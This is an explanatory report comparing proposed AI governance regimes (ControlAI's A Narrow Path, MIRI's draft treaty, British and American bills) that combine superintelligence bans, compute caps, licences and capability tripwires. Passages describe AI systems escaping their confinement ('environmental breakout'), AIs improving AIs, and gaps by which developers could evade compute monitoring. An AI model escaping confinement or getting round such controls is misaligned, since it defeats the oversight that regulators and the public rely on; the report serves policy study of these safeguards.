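# AI regimes that combine a ban on superintelligence, licences for lesser systems and capability tripwires

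## How a ban, a licence and a tripwire fit together

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans across cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but several AI companies say they aim to. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, legislators have drafted laws and treaties to prohibit it. Most of these drafts also require licences for large AI projects short of superintelligence, and list dangerous capabilities that halt a project if they appear, even if the project is licensed. A layered regime is a set of rules that combines these elements for one technology.

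The case for a ban starts from how developers make modern AI. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and engineers cannot read those weights well enough to explain why a system made a particular choice or how it will act in a situation unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with human values, and that humanity could not recover from a failed attempt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task. They also fear that AI that can do AI research might produce something substantially superhuman within months or a few years. The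 drafts therefore tend to restrict precursors too, meaning capabilities or activities that lead towards superintelligence.

A rule of this kind needs something an inspector can check before training begins, and the usual choice is computation. Training consists of many simple arithmetic steps on decimal numbers, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The speed of a chip or a data centre is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The total for a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the length of the run, so it can be calculated in advance. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, for example, perform 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) in about a week and would need about two years to reach 10^24.

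Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Developers find out through capability evaluations, which test whether a model has some dangerous ability, and they can only run these on a model that is at least partly trained.

### What each layer does

The prohibition covers systems that nobody may build, whatever precautions they offer. In most drafts it has two parts, a ban on superintelligence itself and a compute cap, which makes training illegal above a set amount of computation. The cap is included because the number of operations used in training is easier to determine in advance than whether a system will be superintelligent.

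A licence is an authority's permission, given in advance and on conditions, to build something that would otherwise be illegal. Where a regime uses compute to decide who needs a licence, the licensed band lies between the amount considered too small to matter and the cap.

A tripwire is a capability or event, named in advance, that triggers a set response, such as halting work that already has permission.

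Licensing lesser systems can let safety research continue while more dangerous development is banned. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting" dangerous development from "green-lighting" development that has met a safety standard. A regime that only red-lights is simpler, but the usual reason for stopping development is to buy time for safety research. Carlsmith thinks much of that research needs real AI systems to work on, so somebody has to decide which systems researchers may build.

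### Who has proposed such regimes

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes an early version, which combines a global compute cap with safety evaluations that developers would have to pass. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) is a fuller plan from Andrea Miotti's non-profit, ControlAI, and aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), favours a much higher cap alongside licensing. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a full treaty led by the United States and China.

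Two bills followed in September 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote with the support of the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It is a private member's bill, and the law firm Pinsent Masons points out in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that such bills very rarely become law. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has written its rules. The opposing view to all of these proposals is that development should be lawful until it crosses a tripwire.

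### One training run, from application to halt

In a hypothetical example, a company operates under a regime with a compute cap of 10^25 FLOP and a licensed band that begins at 10^23. The regime's tripwires include the ability to carry out AI research without human direction.

The company plans to train a model on 2,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 60 days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the run will take roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under the cap but well inside the licensed band, so starting without permission would be an offence.

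When the company applies, MIRI's draft, which is the most detailed on procedure, would require it to hand over its training code and its estimate of the total computation, and to give supervised access to its data. Inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques, and training could not begin until they had agreed in writing. Suppose they agree, on condition that the company saves copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals and lets the regulator test them.

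Thirty days into the training run, evaluators test a checkpoint. Without help, the model designs an experiment on a smaller AI system, runs it, interprets the result and proposes a better training method. That ability is on the list of forbidden capabilities, so the regulator orders a halt. The company has broken no licence condition and has used only half its permitted computation, but it must stop because the licence covers a training run of a certain size and method, not the forbidden capability. MIRI's draft would let the authority pause a whole class of runs after such a finding, so other companies using the same method might also have to stop.

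When the company applied, there was a number to check against the cap and a plan to judge, but no model to test until a month later. The regime needed the tripwire to make use of tests of the model, the most informative evidence in this case. But if it had relied on the tripwire alone, the company could have begun without anyone examining its methods.

### When the evidence is unclear

The imaginary evaluators got a clear answer, but real tests may well leave evaluators divided. The result then depends on rules that lawyers have long used for doubtful cases. The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. A presumption is a conclusion that stands until someone rebuts it.

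An English tenancy dispute shows all three at work. A landlord who wants to recover a flat under the procedure in question must already have given the tenant certain documents, among them a gas safety record. In the Court of Appeal's *Kameel Khan & Anor v Elena D'Aubigny* (2025), the landlords' solicitors had posted the documents and the tenant said she never received them. The trial judge found that the solicitors had used the right address and that nothing had come back. He then applied the *Interpretation Act 1978*, which treats a properly posted letter as served, and as having arrived when the post would ordinarily bring it, "unless the contrary is proved". With that presumption in place it was for the tenant to show that the documents had not come. She had only her own denial, and she lost. (The Court of Appeal later held that the Act did not apply to these documents. The tenant lost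 again all the same, because her tenancy agreement had its own clause about posted notices.)

The standard of proof in an ordinary civil case is the balance of probabilities. Lord Simon of Glaisdale restated this as odds of at least 51 to 49, according to a speech on the UK Supreme Court's website. The court must decide one way or the other, however close the odds. "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened," Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008). If the party with the burden of proof leaves the court in doubt about a fact, the court treats it as not having happened. The burden decides a case only when the evidence is too evenly balanced for a conclusion, according to a 1927 judgment cited by the Legal Action Group, a legal publisher.

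Dangerous-capability tests could produce evenly balanced evidence quite often. Suppose the hypothetical model completes some of the research tasks and fails others, and the evaluators are evenly split on whether it has the forbidden ability. The outcome then depends on which layer is in force.

- **A ban on superintelligence and nothing else.** The state has to prosecute, and it must prove that the company was building the forbidden thing, to the criminal standard, which is far above 51 to 49. It fails, and the company carries on. Nobody has the power to order a further test, though the company runs the risk that a later model makes the case against it.
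- **A licence and nothing else.** The company has to persuade the regulator that the next stage is safe. Divided evidence does not persuade, so the work stops until the company returns with something better.
- **A tripwire and nothing else.** Development is lawful until a test shows the capability. This test did not, so training continues to the next checkpoint, where the regulator tests again.

A ban in the form of a compute cap prohibits every training run above the cap, even a harmless one, and allows dangerous runs below it, because it doesn't take evidence of capabilities into account.

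Drafters can change these results with a presumption, so that the authorities don't have to prove the fact that would be hardest to prove. MIRI's treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. The British bill presumes a substantial risk once a developer's work has materially improved an AI system's skill in listed areas such as cyberattack.

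Deciding who bears the burden of proof means deciding whether to risk wrongly granting permission or wrongly refusing it. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to make it illegal for a company to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, since nuclear power and commercial flight already face similar demands. But wrongly refusing permission also does harm. If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and reduce other threats to civilisation, each year of delay means deaths that could have been prevented and leaves those threats in place. On Carlsmith's rough figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve in each of the first few years of a pause, but less obviously so after decades. A standard of proof that no developer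 could ever meet would prolong the pause even when further delay was no longer worthwhile.

### Three ways the layers can relate

Once a regime has several layers, someone has to say what happens when they disagree.

The simplest approach is to apply the strictest rule wherever the rules overlap. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short brief on licensing, does this by forbidding certain capabilities even in models too small to need a licence. Overlapping rules could catch more dangerous projects. As a hypothetical example, if three independent checks each missed one dangerous project in five, all three would miss only one in 125. However, the checks are unlikely to be independent. A new training method that needed very little computation would fall below both the cap and the licensing threshold, leaving only the tripwire to catch it. More checks also mean more false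 alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly stopped 5% of safe projects, together they would stop about 14%.

Alternatively, one layer can exempt a project from another. MIRI's draft lets its technical body authorise training above the cap for purposes the body considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. This allows useful work that needs a lot of computation, but it also makes the body an obvious target for pressure. Under the draft, the United States and China can each veto the body's decisions.

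Finally, findings from one layer can change the threshold in another. The technical body in MIRI's proposal may test legally trained models and use the results to decide whether the compute limits are still appropriate. In an urgent case, its head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the two governments approved it.

These arrangements can coexist in one regime, but they would treat the imaginary company differently. If the stricter rule wins, the halt stands and the company cannot use the remaining half of its licence. An exemption might let the run continue if the model were meant for a narrow medical use. If findings can change thresholds, the regulator could lower the cap below about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, because it has just learned that this much compute is enough to produce an automated researcher. Other companies with approved runs of that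 size would then have to shrink or stop them.

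## ControlAI's plan of forbidden capabilities and licences

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan starts from the premise that AI poses a risk of human extinction. Andrea Miotti and colleagues say they wrote it because they could find no other plan that tried to address the whole problem. A year earlier, Miotti and Akash Wasil had proposed a treaty that relied on a compute cap and safety evaluations. *A Narrow Path* still uses compute thresholds but adds bans on particular capabilities, which apply to models of any size.

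The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, called Safety, countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions so that national rules do not break down because of rivalry between states or fail to stop a rogue developer. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn how to measure intelligence and engineer powerful AI that stays under human control.

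Miotti argues for this order in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He compares developers' inability to predict what a larger model will do to the study of heat before anyone could reliably measure temperature. If nobody can predict or control a superintelligence, he says, the country or company that builds one first loses along with everyone else. A careful company could not fix this alone, because even if it discovered a method of control, its competitors could keep releasing systems without it.

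Miotti called the figure of 20 years a "forcing function". It let the drafters test whether the measures as a whole would hold for that long, which is harder than checking that each one helps a little. Governments also take a long time to build institutions, and Miotti thought some experts would find 20 years too short. Other AI development would continue in the meantime, and Miotti expects it to transform work and education within five to ten years even without superintelligence.

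The interviewer objected that controlling what everyone on earth may build would be authoritarian. Miotti answered that states already forbid private citizens to make nuclear or biological weapons, and few people mind. Acting early should also take less surveillance than acting late. The most powerful AI currently needs large, expensive data centres that inspectors can find. If dangerous systems spread to millions of computers, governments could contain them only by watching far more people. This is a good argument for acting soon if the systems are dangerous enough to need containing.

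### The four prohibitions

ControlAI later condensed its national measures into the brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It proposes turning a country's AI safety institute, which now only studies and advises, into a regulator with legal powers. ControlAI submitted the American version, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), to the White House in March 2025. This version proposes an agency led by commissioners from both main parties and suggests that fees from the companies it regulates could fund it. All versions contain the same four prohibitions, with some important differences in wording.

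The first prohibition is on superintelligence. ControlAI writes that AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks". The brief mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" as a way to decide which developers to regulate, and a board advised by scientists would set the thresholds. But Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that no proper measure of machine intelligence exists, and that computation is only the best available substitute. An inspector would therefore struggle to say how close a model was to surpassing human intelligence. The other three prohibitions are easier to apply because a system can break them well before it surpasses humans at everything.

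The second ban is on "unbounded" AI. Nobody may develop or deploy a system without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Miotti compares this to building a bridge, where engineers calculate the load it can bear before anyone drives over it. An AI developer would likewise have to state in advance what its system will not do, at least for abilities that worry the authorities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

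Showing that a narrow system lacks a forbidden capability is fairly easy. A model trained only on medical images to detect cancer is very unlikely to start hacking computers, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, produces only protein structures. For a general model, Miotti suggested that a developer might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked any out from other text. A developer might also study the model's internal workings closely enough to rule out an ability. ControlAI would let the company choose the method. Later sections of the law would have to settle how good the evidence must be, and a harmless model may still be illegal because its developer could not show beforehand that it was harmless.

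The versions differ on what a safety case has to establish. In one, ControlAI describes it as an argument for why the AI "won't use the capabilities of concern". Under this wording, a model that could write malicious software might be legal if its developer could show that it would always refuse to. ControlAI's British version calls for a robust safety case "regarding capabilities of concern", which leaves open whether the model may have the capability at all. The campaign's later summary, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, again refers to use, requiring companies to demonstrate before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

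The third prohibition covers "environmental breakout", ControlAI's term for a system's escape from the computers or networks to which its developer has confined it. It also covers access to outside systems that the owner has authorised, if the regulator considers the access unsafe by design. A company that gave an AI agent the passwords to all its servers could therefore break the rule even if it consented to everything the agent did. The interviewer suggested that companies would prevent escapes in their own interest. Miotti doubted this because a model with wide access is more useful in the short term and competitors will be tempted to offer one.

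Independent inspectors would judge whether a system had broken out, and the company would have to prove that it was not deliberately building models able to do so. If it found that a model had this ability anyway, it would have to remove or constrain the ability, and if it could not, the model "shouldn't be around". ControlAI's general brief forbids systems that are *able* to escape, while the British version requires only that they do not escape. Under the first wording, a regulator could act on a laboratory test, but under the second, the developer might not break the rule until the system had escaped.

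The fourth prohibition is on AIs improving AIs. Miotti regards it as essential because a system that can improve itself, or build a better successor, could outgrow any other limit. For example, if a model discovered a training method that needed a twentieth of the usual computation, a project that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 5 × 10^24 and drop below the threshold for a training licence in ControlAI's scheme.

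*A Narrow Path* avoids banning ordinary software by applying this rule only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them line by line. Modern language models are made this way. Programmers could still use handwritten code to improve other handwritten code. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the rule should stop GPT-4 from giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5, for example. The rule would still allow people to use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips, although better chips also speed up AI development.

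A researcher who asks a language model for some code and uses it in the next model falls somewhere in between. Miotti accepted that this is a matter of degree. Companies would need internal procedures and staff training, and the courts would decide the hard cases.

### The three licences

The licences cover training, computing facilities and applications.

A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. The application would have to include a detailed plan for reducing risks, with procedures for shutting the system down if the risk becomes unacceptable. ControlAI wants to make the licence require plans that match the commitments AI companies made voluntarily at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

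A cloud provider or data centre needs a compute licence if it operates above 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about 100 H100 chips at full speed. It must track its hardware and, much like a bank, know who its customers are. The regulator can then look for large training runs without relying on developers to report themselves.

Any single facility that could train a model at the 10^25 FLOP training threshold in a reasonable time would already need a compute licence, which is required from 10^17 FLOP/s. A facility running at exactly 10^17 FLOP/s would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds to reach the training threshold. That is about 3.2 years of continuous work at full speed, or about eight years if the chips achieve 40% of it. To finish the same run in 100 days, a developer would need about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, nearly twelve times the licence threshold.

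The margin is smaller if a developer spreads the work across several data centres. Ten data centres, each just below the threshold, could together perform 10^25 FLOP in about four months if their owners linked them efficiently. The run would still need a training licence, but none of the ten would have had to record its customers, so the regulator might never find out about it.

The application licence is for companies that build products on a licensed model. ControlAI's submission to the White House proposes that these companies declare the product's purpose and the sector in which people will use it. This is partly to stop a developer from getting a powerful general-purpose model approved for one narrow use and then selling it for other uses. The licence also covers modifications, because a company can make a model more capable after training.

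Approval would be automatic where a new application closely resembled an approved one and brought no significant rise in capability. A law firm that used a licensed model to summarise letters, as other firms already did, would presumably get its licence at once, though it might still need permission from its own industry's regulator. If another company connected the same model to laboratory equipment, the regulator would probably want to review it. ControlAI does not define a "significant" upgrade, though a loose definition would let dangerous modifications through and a strict one would overwhelm the regulator with routine products.

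### How the layers interact

Under ControlAI's scheme, the hypothetical company would not need a training licence for its planned run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP on 2,000 chips, because the run is less than half the threshold. Its data centre would need a compute licence, because the chips perform about 8 × 10^17 useful operations a second. The model would still be illegal once it turned out to be able to conduct AI research, because the prohibitions apply to models of any size.

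A training licence would not protect a developer that broke a prohibition. ControlAI would let the regulator revoke the developer's licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it through the criminal courts, although the British version of the plan omits this list of sanctions. All versions would also let the regulator's board order the shutdown of a model or an application. Under the general brief, the board would not first have to establish that anyone had broken a rule, so it could presumably act on a worrying test result while blame was still in dispute.

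The scheme is weakest at detecting small illegal models, because developers don't have to file a plan or open a training run to inspection if it uses less than 10^25 FLOP. The regulator might learn of a dangerous model from a data centre's records or from an employee, or after the model had caused harm. It would have ample power to respond, but it might find out too late for that to help.

Punishing companies for what they find could make this worse. Miotti was forgiving in the interview, saying that a company that discovers a dangerous ability should remove it. But the brief does not distinguish between a developer that built a forbidden capability on purpose and one that found it by accident and reported it. If both risked prosecution, a nervous company would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

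A reader of Miotti and colleagues' online summary raised a similar worry about emergency shutdowns. Cloud providers and AI developers might hesitate to pull the switch because it would be costly for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it was used needlessly. After a second look, the reader thought the plan might already provide for this through controls built into the chips, with companies handling shutdowns only until such chips were widespread.

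### Objections to the plan

Within days of publication, one commenter on the summary thought the ban on AIs improving AIs should be dropped. The commenter thought it would add little protection against most threats, and that any version strict enough to be useful would be too unpopular to pass. They preferred a less demanding plan, with the other three conditions and more rules that take effect only when danger appears.

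Miotti and colleagues replied that the definition of found systems had dealt with the burden, because it left most harmless software untouched. The commenter then asked whether the definition still covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, since developers find their weights by optimisation. If it did, the commenter said, the rule was still "fairly onerous".

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. The definition protects people who write conventional software, but the objection was about the burden on AI developers, who work with found systems all day. Miotti acknowledged in the interview that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers in 2024, and developers rely on such help far more now. Banning only "considerable" help would be less disruptive, but a court would then have to decide how much help is considerable. The reason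 for the rule still stands, though. If AI research does accelerate sharply once machines carry it out, the other limits may fail quickly, and a plan without the rule needs another way to deal with that risk.

Another reader thought the main weakness was that monitoring large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms. Miotti made a similar point in Persuasion in June 2026 to argue for urgency, warning that better algorithms and more efficient chips could, possibly within a few years, make superintelligence so cheap to build that monitoring becomes impossible. That is a strong reason to start now, but it is also a problem for a plan that is supposed to last 20 years, because the compute and training licences would stop being effective long before the end. The regulator's board could lower the thresholds as methods improved, but each reduction would subject more ordinary computer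 users to the intrusive surveillance that Miotti hopes to avoid.

A more general critique came from a one-day event in June 2025 where participants looked for flaws in the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* preserves the abstract of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, written for Apart Research, a group that runs short research competitions on AI safety. Giftson found the definitions vague, the rules on capabilities technically unsound and the licensing system inequitable, and thought states had too little reason to sign. Giftson's proposed remedies include oversight that begins at the chip factory and a moratorium on general AI systems until researchers have better tools for analysing them. Even with these changes, Giftson did not think the plan could guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The abstract is one paragraph with no supporting argument, so it carries limited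 weight, but the event's reviewer also singled out the lack of incentives to join.

Miotti's argument gives a government some reason to ban superintelligence even if other governments do not. If superintelligence would destroy whoever builds it, a ban protects the government's own citizens. ControlAI therefore wants individual countries to legislate first and build pressure for a treaty. Phase 1 is supposed to produce an international system that benefits everyone who takes part.

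This will persuade a government that already believes in the danger, but one that thinks the risk is small, or trusts its own engineers to manage it, will mainly see what it would lose by holding back while others continue. A government's incentives may also change over time. A country that imports its advanced chips has good reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers, but less reason once it can make its own. ControlAI's pitch to the White House shows how much bargaining remains. The pitch describes an international deal in which countries such as Britain, France and China accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and pay a share of the cost. In return, it offers them protection from the risk, which it describes as safety for everyone on the planet, but no access to American chips or models.

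## MIRI's draft treaty and its three training bands

MIRI's draft begins with a treaty, whereas ControlAI would have countries legislate first and build up to one. Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. The drafters accept that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to agree to the treaty, and offer it as something to work towards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sketches one route, in which the two countries would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, then test ways of checking compliance, and finally agree on limits.

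An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It defines superintelligence the same way and sets the same limit on unmonitored chips, but gives enforcement to a large international agency. The thresholds have not changed since November 2025. Scher and colleagues repeated them in a 2026 conference paper, as did MIRI in its May 2026 summary.

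### A ban on superintelligence and on progress towards it

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose superhuman cognitive ability means it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Even a friendly system with that ability would be illegal. This threshold is much higher than ControlAI's, which forbids AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. No inspector could safely test whether a system meets the draft's definition, and by the time anyone was sure that one did, a ban would be of little use.

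Article I also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce one. Scher and colleagues compare this with an international ban on laser weapons designed to blind people. That agreement forbids countries to use such weapons or pass them on, but it doesn't try to stop anyone from testing one or making one by accident. A laser weapon made by accident can be left unused, but the drafters think a single accidental superintelligence could kill everyone, so their treaty has to prevent accidental creation too.

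The phrase "materially advance" would be nearly impossible to apply on its own, since a faster chip or better software might count. The later articles replace it with limits on training, chips and research.

### The bands

The draft sorts training runs by how much computation they use. The times below assume 16 H100 chips, the largest group the draft would allow outside a monitored facility.

| Training computation | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
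|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Legal only with prior approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with some exceptions | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

Several well-known models of 2025 took more computation to train than the cap allows. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the cap, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. ControlAI would require a training licence only from 10^25, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft bans training. The imaginary company's planned run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would reach the cap about a quarter of the way through.

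The cap is this low mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP with 2025 algorithms to be safe, and they want some margin in case algorithms improve before the treaty takes effect. They also think setting the cap too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low, because there may be no chance to correct it, whereas a cap that is too low deprives the world of some useful models until the authorities raise it.

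The cap restricts training, but people may still run existing models. For some time after the treaty took effect, the most capable general models would therefore be ones trained before the limits applied. The draft limits post-training separately to prevent companies from getting round the cap by improving one of these models. Post-training is any training that follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Under the draft, all further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall files that thousands of people have downloaded, but they can still try to stop large-scale retraining.

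These limits apply to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A laboratory could retrain an old model twelve times, using 9 × 10^21 FLOP each time. Each run would stay under the reporting threshold, but together they would use about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the post-training limit. An inspector could argue that twelve planned stages count as one run, because the draft's definition of a training run includes "iterative self-play or curriculum training". It would be safer to write a cumulative limit into the treaty.

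Developers would need no permission for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. The drafters chose this figure because hobbyists are unlikely to reach it by accident and because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless. Small projects would still have to obey the treaty's research restrictions, which apply at any scale.

### How a run gets approved

The treaty's technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, must receive a report with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation before a training run in the middle band starts. A log records which data the agency's staff open, since the data may contain medical records or trade secrets. If the developer doesn't give the staff enough access, the agency can refuse the run for that reason alone.

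Two inspectors, one representing the United States and one representing China, must then be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. This applies in every member country, so a French university that wanted to use its 16 chips for a fortnight would need both inspectors' approval.

Engineers often adjust settings during a training run, so the agency would approve a set of small modifications in advance. The developer would report any that it used. The agency could also ask for checkpoints during the run and for the finished model, and could order a pause if it found something worrying.

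The inspectors' main technical task is to compare the code with a whitelist of approved methods. The whitelist covers everything that shapes a model's weights, including the architecture, data preparation and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. It doesn't cover prompting, which changes only the instructions a user gives a finished model. The whitelist is a default prohibition, meaning that a training method is illegal unless someone with authority has permitted it. It therefore excludes methods nobody has thought of yet, which a list of forbidden methods would miss.

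The whitelist also helps inspectors find illegal research. If a company submits code with an unfamiliar and unusually efficient training method, someone may have breached the treaty by developing it. However, a company that had developed a method illegally would have a strong reason to leave it out of its application and use it in a run too small to report.

The two-signature rule should reassure the American and Chinese governments, which don't trust each other to inspect honestly. It could also be slow, because inspectors would have to deal with academic projects as well as a handful of large companies. Sixteen chips are about what a well-funded university laboratory owns, according to MIRI, and they reach the middle band in just over a week. If relations between the two countries worsened over something else, either could hold up AI training everywhere by withholding its inspectors.

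### Exceptions above the cap

The technical agency can authorise supervised training above the cap for safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China vetoes it. The agency's Director-General can add other purposes that seem safe. An exception can create a presumption of approval for a project within the middle band.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants to train a model on medical scans with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. The hospitals could get permission if the Director-General judged the project safe and neither government objected, but an ordinary developer could not. In practice, the draft has a second licensing scheme inside the prohibition, with fewer written rules than the scheme for the band below.

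The exceptions make sense because computation is a poor guide to the danger of a specialised system. A model trained only on X-rays will not develop dangerous general abilities, however long it trains. But the draft grants exceptions according to a model's purpose, which doesn't limit what the model can do. A developer might argue that a good medical assistant has to read the scientific literature, talk to patients and write software to analyse results. That would be a general-purpose model, even if it were labelled medical. The treaty's research article sets a better test, because it favours work on specific applications only if the work "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". Article IV would be tighter if it applied the same test to exceptions.

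The exception for safety evaluations raises a similar difficulty. Researchers may need a fairly capable model to study how capable models go wrong, and the exception is the obvious way to get one. They might learn more from a larger model, but building it would bring them closer to what the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

Training limits are of little use if people can train in secret, so the draft also controls the hardware. Any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared to the technical agency and open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 of them match roughly 50 to 160 home computers.

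Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working out how long an unmonitored group of chips would take to reach each threshold. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but quicker to process. The drafters assume that the chips achieve half their top speed, so 16 of them would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The cap of 10^24 is a hundred times larger and would take two years.

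Two years is long enough to deter most people, and it gives informers or suspicious neighbours plenty of time to report the training. The post-training limit is much easier to break undetected. At the same speed, 16 unmonitored chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so someone who had downloaded a powerful old model could make an illegally large change to it without owning enough chips to attract an inspection. The drafters accept that the limit on unmonitored chips might have to fall to eight, which would double the time to about five months.

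The obvious way to cheat is to divide a large cluster into many small ones. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task. Ten data centres working on a single training run would therefore count as one cluster, which closes a gap that ControlAI's scheme leaves open. The November version also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, to make illegal training across several sites harder.

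Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and send the technical agency a register. They would update the register every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, and owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

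Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use or rerunning declared work. One option is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If the agency couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

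It is uncertain how many clusters governments could find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The legal limit is therefore well below the size they are confident anyone could detect. To find smaller clusters, the treaty depends on sales records, police work and whistleblowers, to whom member countries would offer asylum.

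### Controlled and banned research

Developers can also make AI more capable with the same computation by finding better algorithms. The draft therefore restricts research on significant improvements in training general-purpose AI, methods of training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

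A division of the technical agency would sort restricted research topics into two categories, controlled and banned. Scientists could pursue controlled research as long as their government monitored it and made it available to the division for review. Nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. The draft restricts research on more efficient AI chips, for example, but doesn't assign it to either category, so chip designers couldn't tell from the treaty whether they could continue under monitoring or would face prosecution.

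Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries of banned methods. ControlAI's brief has no equivalent. International officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the field is small. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced models. Those few hundred would be fairly easy to follow. But the top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They concede that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a completely different approach to machine intelligence might escape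 notice.

### Who decides

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the arrangement. It sets policy and the budget, appoints the Director-General for a four-year term and can veto anything the technical agency does. The council's decisions must be unanimous. Other countries can send a representative to the division that classifies research, and the council may invite them to its discussions, but they have no vote on changes to the treaty.

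The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It instead proposed an assembly of all member countries and a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Scher and colleagues prefer a smaller council because it can act faster and because no agreement would work without the two countries that lead in AI.

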